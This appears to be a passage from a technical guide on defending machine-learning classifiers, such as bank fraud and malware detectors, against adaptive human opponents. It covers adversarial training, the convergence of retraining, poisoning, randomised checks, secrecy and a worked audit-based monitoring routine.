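min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

S is the set of alterations the attacker may make, usually all those within a budget b. One round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples and calculate how the penalty for each would change if each part of the input changed slightly.
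2. Alter each input, within the budget, in the direction that raises the penalty. If the budget applies to each feature separately, every feature moves up or down by b. If it applies to the total size of the alteration, the most influential features move furthest.
3. Calculate the penalty for the altered inputs, keeping their original labels, and adjust θ to reduce it.
4. Take another batch and calculate new alterations, because the old ones were designed for the old θ.

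The choice of S affects which patterns the model learns. For a linear model with a squared penalty, Moayeri and colleagues show that the attacker's best alteration raises the penalty from (y − θ·x)² to

(|y − θ·x| + b‖θ‖)²

Here ‖θ‖ is the size of the model's weights, measured in a way that depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose a genuine feature and a spurious one nearly always have the same value. A model can put a weight of 1 on the genuine feature or 0.5 on each and make almost the same predictions either way.

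| The budget limits | Size of the weights, ‖θ‖ | Weight of 1 on one feature | Weights of 0.5 on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the changes | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| The Euclidean length of the alteration | Euclidean length of the weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| Each change separately | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two budgets, training favours the model that also uses the spurious feature. Under the third, it favours neither model unless the spurious feature varies over a wider range. If that feature's values are twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on it alone gives the same predictions with half the total weight.

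Moayeri and colleagues found the same tendency in their twenty image classifiers, which covered two network sizes, two kinds of budget and five budget levels. One benchmark pastes objects onto backgrounds from either other pictures of the same class or random pictures. Nine of the ten networks trained with a Euclidean budget, and five of the ten trained with a per-feature budget, lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than ordinary networks did. One of the Euclidean networks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same size.

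Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the team checked whether adversarially trained networks were worse at everything. When blur and noise affected the whole picture, they kept about the same fraction of their ordinary accuracy as other networks. They kept a smaller fraction on photographs of household objects in unfamiliar settings and positions, which suggests that reliance on the usual surroundings contributed to the larger loss.

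In another experiment, the team tinted small photographs so that the colour usually matched the class. The more often the tint matched the class, the better the classifier withstood attacks, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. A good score against simulated attacks can therefore come from a dataset-specific pattern that the simulated attacker was too limited to change. A real opponent who could tint the whole picture could change it.

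The two aims do not always conflict. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied data with one genuine and one spurious feature. They trained a linear classifier, altered the training data to mislead it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. They then tested both classifiers on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time.

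With a small per-feature budget, the second classifier could do better than the first if the spurious feature was only moderately reliable in training, or if it was highly reliable but the genuine feature was easier to learn. If the spurious feature was both highly reliable and easier to learn, the second classifier could do worse under either a per-feature or a Euclidean budget. The team got similar results when they recalculated the attack at every training step, but all their data was synthetic. Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge that it is difficult to measure how easy a feature is to learn in real data, so an owner can't easily tell which case applies.

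The owner should therefore simulate the changes a real opponent could practically make, and also test the result at other sites. Training for attacks can reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier classifier designed on the assumption that attackers had already disguised their cases in the best possible way. When attackers changed nothing, it misclassified some cases that the ordinary version classified correctly. Training on one simulated attack also does not protect against the next, as the successive Go defences showed.

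### When repeated retraining settles down

Retraining on real attacks avoids having to guess what opponents will do, but the new model changes what they do next. *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which this process settles down. In each round, the owner collects cases while the model with parameters θ_t is in use, and then chooses the parameters that would have done best on them:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises E_{z~D(θ_t)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

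Here z is a case with its label, and D(θ_t) is the distribution of cases that the model brings about. Repeated retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε measures how much the cases change when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the resulting cases can differ by at most εd. The distance between two sets of cases is the smallest average distance the cases in the first set must move to turn it into the second.

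The other two symbols describe the penalty. β limits how fast its slope can change when the parameters or the cases change. γ is its minimum curvature, so when γ is large, the penalty rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values. When the cases shift, the best parameters can move further if β is large and less far if γ is large. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

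Suppose a bank predicts the typical size of a fraudulent payment, and fraudsters respond to a prediction of θ dollars by asking for 1,200 − εθ, so they ask for less when the prediction is higher. For a squared penalty, β and γ are equal, so retraining should converge when ε is below 1. Starting from a prediction of 400 with ε = 0.5, the bank next predicts 1,000, 700, 850 and 775, approaching 800. With ε = 1, the predictions alternate between 800 and 400 forever. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* notes that retraining can fail exactly at the convergence threshold.

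At 800 the bank has no reason to retrain, because fraudsters who face that prediction ask for 800. Such a model is called performatively stable. A stable model may not be the best one available, since another might make people's behaviour easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* proves that stable and best models are close together when ε is small compared with γ, provided the penalty doesn't change too sharply from one case to another.

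The paper also tests retraining in a simulation of loan applicants that combines real credit records with invented responses. The simulated applicants shift their features in proportion to the model's weights, so a small change to the model changes their behaviour only slightly, but it could change fraudsters' behaviour a lot.

### How an opponent can keep retraining in a cycle

An opponent who switches abruptly can make the sensitivity infinite. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. A prediction of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. That produces an outcome of 1, so retraining changes the prediction back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. A tiny change in the prediction near one half can change the outcome by a full unit,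 so no finite ε describes the response, and no stable model exists.

Abrupt responses are common because most models support yes-or-no decisions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that acting on a threshold makes the cases change abruptly, even without an opponent. For example, if a school gives extra help to pupils below a cut-off, the chance of graduating may jump at that cut-off.

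The bank's fraud detector can fall into the same cycle if the bank retrains it only on the latest records. Fraudsters beat the original detector with the honest-looking mark and the retrained one with the fraudulent-looking mark. A detector trained on the second set of attacks makes the same decisions as the original, so the cycle starts again. If the fraudsters adapt as soon as each detector goes into use, the bank never catches any of them.

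Training on both sets of attacked records, in equal amounts, breaks this cycle. Each mark then appears on half of the frauds, so the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.05 = 10 for the fraudulent-looking mark and 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, for the honest-looking one. The stable sign still multiplies the ratio by 4 if it looks suspicious and by 0.25 if it looks honest. The detector therefore follows the either-clue rule, flagging a payment when either the mark or the sign is suspicious, because the product is 2.5 when only the mark is suspicious and about 2.1 when only the sign is.

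The bank has to keep enough examples of each old trick in the training data, because new records will gradually outnumber them. Otherwise, the detector may start relying on the mark again, and the fraudsters can reuse a trick that once worked.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study an owner who retrains on all past cases rather than only the latest ones, then picks at random among the models from every round. They prove that, for suitable penalties, this mixture approaches stability however abruptly the population responds. This means that, on average, no single model would have done much better on the cases the mixture brought about. The possible advantage shrinks roughly as (ln T)/T after T rounds.

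In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1, training on all past outcomes gives the predictions 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, ..., which approach one half. The squared penalty falls from 1 per round in the endless cycle to about 0.25, but a prediction of one half gives no information about which outcome will occur.

The theorem only limits regret, so every available model could still do badly. Its basic version also assumes that a given model always leads to the same cases, which is false if fraudsters remember old tricks. Farina and Perdomo, however, extend the result to cases that depend on the whole history of models.

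### How quickly detectors decay

Recent measurements show that retraining helps, but by very different amounts. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud detectors over four successive periods and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

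F1 fell by 24% to 30% for every model. The detector without retraining fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while the best retrained one scored 0.22 in the last period. Retraining kept F1 6.4% to 9.5% higher but did not stop the decline. The steepest drop came when the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. Precision falls when fraud becomes rarer, even if the detector works as well as before, so the lower fraud rate may explain a small part of the decline.

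*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) found a larger benefit from retraining when it compared four kinds of classifier on 20 combinations of malware families. The worst kind with periodic retraining had a higher average accuracy (93.3%) than the best kind without retraining (84.2%), and made less than half as many errors.

*ADAPT* (2025) found that decay also varies between malware datasets. Some detectors did well on one collection of Windows malware without any updates, but performance fell more on Android malware. On one Android dataset, Insomnia, an earlier detector that updates itself, worked steadily for about two years and then declined sharply, so a one-year test would have given no warning.

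None of these results separates the effect of opponents from ordinary drift. But malware authors do adapt deliberately. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners such as VirusTotal, read the results, and change the code until no scanner detects it. A new program may therefore already evade current detectors when it reaches its first victim.

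The usual response, according to *Trident*, is to have experts periodically label some new samples and retrain the model on them. Owners often choose the samples that look least like the training data, which makes good use of the experts' time. But a malicious program that an opponent has made look ordinary is unlikely to be chosen.

### How opponents can steer retraining

Retraining also gives opponents some influence over the next model. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) analyses a simple detector that accepts any case within a fixed distance of the average of its training cases, then adds the accepted cases to its training data. An attacker can keep submitting cases just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the case they eventually want accepted. Each batch moves the average and the boundary towards that case.

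If the detector starts with N ordinary cases and the attacker wants to move the centre by D times the accepted distance, the number of attack cases M must satisfy

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 ordinary cases, an attacker needs at least 1,718 attack cases to move the centre by one such distance, and at least 19,086 to move it by three. The formula assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data, so the attacker would need more if new ordinary cases were also being added.

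A detector shouldn't learn from its own decisions without independent labels. Barreno and colleagues (2010) propose a further check on suspicious training examples. The owner trains the model with and without an example, compares the two versions on a trusted set of labelled cases, and rejects the example if it causes substantially more errors. Their 2006 paper suggests testing every retrained detector on known intrusions and their variants. If the detector misses an unusually large number, someone may have tampered with its training data.

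### Choosing checks at random

If an opponent can defeat any fixed model, the owner can make the model harder to predict. Suppose an inspector has time to run only one of two checks on each shipment. A smuggler can fake the result of only one, and must choose which before seeing the inspector's choice.

| | Smuggler fakes check A | Smuggler fakes check B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector runs check A | Passes | Caught |
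| Inspector runs check B | Caught | Passes |

If the inspector always runs check A and the smuggler knows it, the smuggler fakes A and is never caught. If the inspector runs A with probability p and check B otherwise, a smuggler who fakes A is caught with probability 1 − p, and one who fakes B is caught with probability p. The smuggler will choose the option with the lower probability, so the inspector does best with p = 1/2 and catches half of the smugglers, as in matching pennies.

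Using two checks equally often isn't always best. Suppose that check A catches 90% of smugglers who haven't faked it, check B catches 60%, and a smuggler can fake only one. If the inspector uses each check half the time, the smuggler does best to fake A, and the inspector catches only 30%. If the inspector instead uses A with probability p, faking A and faking B are equally risky when 0.6(1 − p) = 0.9p, which gives p = 0.4. The inspector then catches 36% whichever check the smuggler fakes. The inspector should use the stronger check less often because smugglers have more reason to prepare for it.

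Randomising is useful here because the inspector can't run both checks. If both were possible and perfectly reliable, the inspector would catch every smuggler. A computer can often run several checks on every case with little extra work, so random choice is better suited to checks that take up a person's time, such as telephoning a customer or examining a program by hand.

Choosing randomly between detectors can also be worse than ignoring an easily faked pattern. Suppose the bank uses its original detector half the time, at random, and otherwise uses the one that trusts the fraudulent-looking mark. Fraudsters do best with the honest-looking mark, which always passes the first detector and passes the second 20% of the time. The bank then catches 40% of frauds and flags 12% of honest payments. At the earlier prices this costs 7,128, compared with 10,395 for the original detector alone and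 3,960 for the stable sign alone.

Some detectors randomise over parts of the input instead. Barreno and colleagues (2010) describe Anagram, which looks for intrusions by testing randomly chosen stretches of a message's data. An attacker therefore has to make every stretch that Anagram might select look normal, as well as the message as a whole.

### When repeated queries undo the protection

Random inspection protects less against a smuggler who can keep trying without penalty than against one who has a single attempt. If the inspector searches each time with probability 1/2, independently of earlier choices, the smuggler's chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 94% for four attempts. A malware author who can test copies in private faces almost no penalty for failure, so random decisions give little protection.

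The owner could make the random choice once for each account and keep it secret. Repeating an attempt on the same account would then give the same result, but the opponent could open several accounts, or find out which check applies and fake what it looks for. Queries can also reveal how often the owner uses each check. About 100 are enough to estimate a probability to within ten percentage points, so an opponent would soon notice a strong preference. Barreno and colleagues (2010) conclude that randomising makes the attacker work harder for the information in the answers but doesn't remove it. They think it is suitable in only a few situations.

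Randomising works better when opponents lose more from a failed attempt. In the fraud example, a successful fraud is worth 20. If half of all attempts fail, fraud becomes unprofitable once each failure costs more than 20, for example because the bank closes an account that was expensive to obtain. Limiting the number of attempts has a similar effect. The owner also has to consider ordinary users. The 2006 paper notes that a randomised model makes more errors on ordinary cases, and that nobody had established how much randomness was best.

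### What secrecy protects

Owners can try to hide the training data, the features, the model and its answers. Barreno and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers know the learning algorithm. They think hiding the features may be realistic for systems with few installations, but doubt that hiding the training data achieves much.

A company that trains one detector for all its customers has more data and can react to a new attack everywhere at once. However, any opponent who gets a copy can test attacks on it, and those that succeed will work against every customer. Training a separate detector for each customer avoids this, but each detector has less data to learn from.

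An opponent without a copy of the model can still learn a great deal from its answers. Suppose a spammer has one message that passes the filter and one that doesn't. The spammer can make a message halfway between them, see whether it passes, and repeat with the half that still contains the boundary. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance between the messages. Barreno and colleagues (2010) report a proof that, for linear classifiers and simple penalties for changing a message, an attacker can find the successful disguise with the lowest penalty in a manageable number of queries.

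The owner can slow this down by giving opponents less feedback. Spam filters, for example, can stop sending bounce messages and loading remote images, either of which may tell a spammer what happened to an email. The 2006 paper also suggests making attackers believe that the detector overlooks a particular intrusion. A sudden rise in that intrusion would reveal that someone was acting on the false information. The paper calls its proposed defences speculative, and this one could fail badly if the detector did miss the intrusion.

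Secrecy can hurt both honest applicants and the institution. In the loan model from Góis and colleagues, a bank requires an income of 40,000. An applicant from a less favourable background earns 35,000 and could raise that by 5,000. If the rule is public, the applicant reaches 40,000, gets the loan and repays it. If the rule is secret and the applicant guesses 37,000, the applicant does extra work but is still rejected, and the bank loses a customer who would have repaid. An applicant who guesses 45,000 gets the loan but does 5,000 worth of unnecessary work.

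This argument is much weaker for fraud detection, where people don't meet the rule by improving. Secrecy still harms honest people there, since a developer whose program is flagged by mistake may not be able to find out what to change. The model's owner can reduce this harm by explaining individual decisions to people whose identity they have verified, without publishing the full list of features. In either setting, the owner should first ask how well the model would perform if its details leaked.

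### A monitoring routine

Even with these defences, the owner still needs to measure the model's performance. A basic monitoring routine needs true labels, a separate detection rate, some features held in reserve, and a rule for withdrawing the model. The following version uses the bank's original detector, but the same calculations work for other detectors once the owner substitutes their costs and rates.

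True labels should come from blind random audits. Each week, the bank picks 1,000 payments at random from those the detector passed and gives them to investigators, together with a random sample of those it flagged. The selection needs to be random because a successful fraudster would hide among payments that look ordinary. The investigators should not see the detector's decision or score, because they may look less carefully at a payment they know has passed. They also need evidence the fraudster didn't supply, such as confirmation from the cardholder.

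The bank can then estimate the detection rate as

F·a / (F·a + P·b)

where F and P are the numbers of payments flagged and passed, and a and b are the shares of fraud that investigators found in the two samples. In the training conditions, 10,000 payments include 95 flagged frauds and 5 missed ones, so the rate is 95%. The bank needs this figure as well as accuracy, which hardly changes when fraudsters fake the mark. It should also calculate the rate for large payments separately.

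Weekly audits take time, so the bank may want quicker warnings between them. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) measured how stable the links between features and labels stayed over time, and found that drops in stability often accompanied drops in F1. The match was not exact, so a warning should lead to an extra audit rather than automatic retraining. Barreno and colleagues also suggest looking for a sudden cluster of cases near the model's decision boundary, which may mean someone is probing it.

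Reserve features are facts the bank records but doesn't use in the live detector, such as how long a customer takes to fill in the form. Fraudsters who adjust their payments until the live detector passes them get no feedback about these features. The bank should test them on the audited payments every month, because an untested feature may be useless when needed. It should also release them one at a time, since fraudsters can learn about each one as soon as it affects a decision.

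The bank should write the rule for withdrawing the original detector before an attack, when nobody is under pressure to defend it. At the earlier prices, the detector costs less than the stable sign alone only if it catches more than 65 of every 100 frauds. At exactly 65, both cost 3,960, because the detector misses 35 frauds at 99 each and raises 495 false alarms at 1 each. A suitable rule would be to withdraw the detector if investigators find four or more frauds among the 1,000 passed payments.

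| Situation | Detection rate | Frauds expected in the audit | Chance of finding four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 95% | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Break-even point | 65% | 3.7 | 51% |
| All fraudsters fake the mark | 0% | 10.5 | 99% |

With weekly audits, this rule would withdraw a healthy detector about once every nine years, but would almost always catch a complete failure at the first audit. A detector at the break-even point has about a 76% chance of triggering the rule within two weeks. A general rise in fraud could also trigger it, so the bank should compare the detection rate with earlier rates when looking for the cause.

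Once the rule applies, the bank should switch immediately to the detector that uses only the stable sign. Fraudsters may need only a small change to beat a model retrained on the latest attack, and the Cylance patch shows how little a quick fix may achieve, so the bank should test the retrained model before relying on it. It should first test the model against an opponent that trains to beat it, then run it alongside the live detector on audited payments. If the model does better than the stable sign in both tests, the bank can deploy it with a new withdrawal threshold based on the model's error rates.
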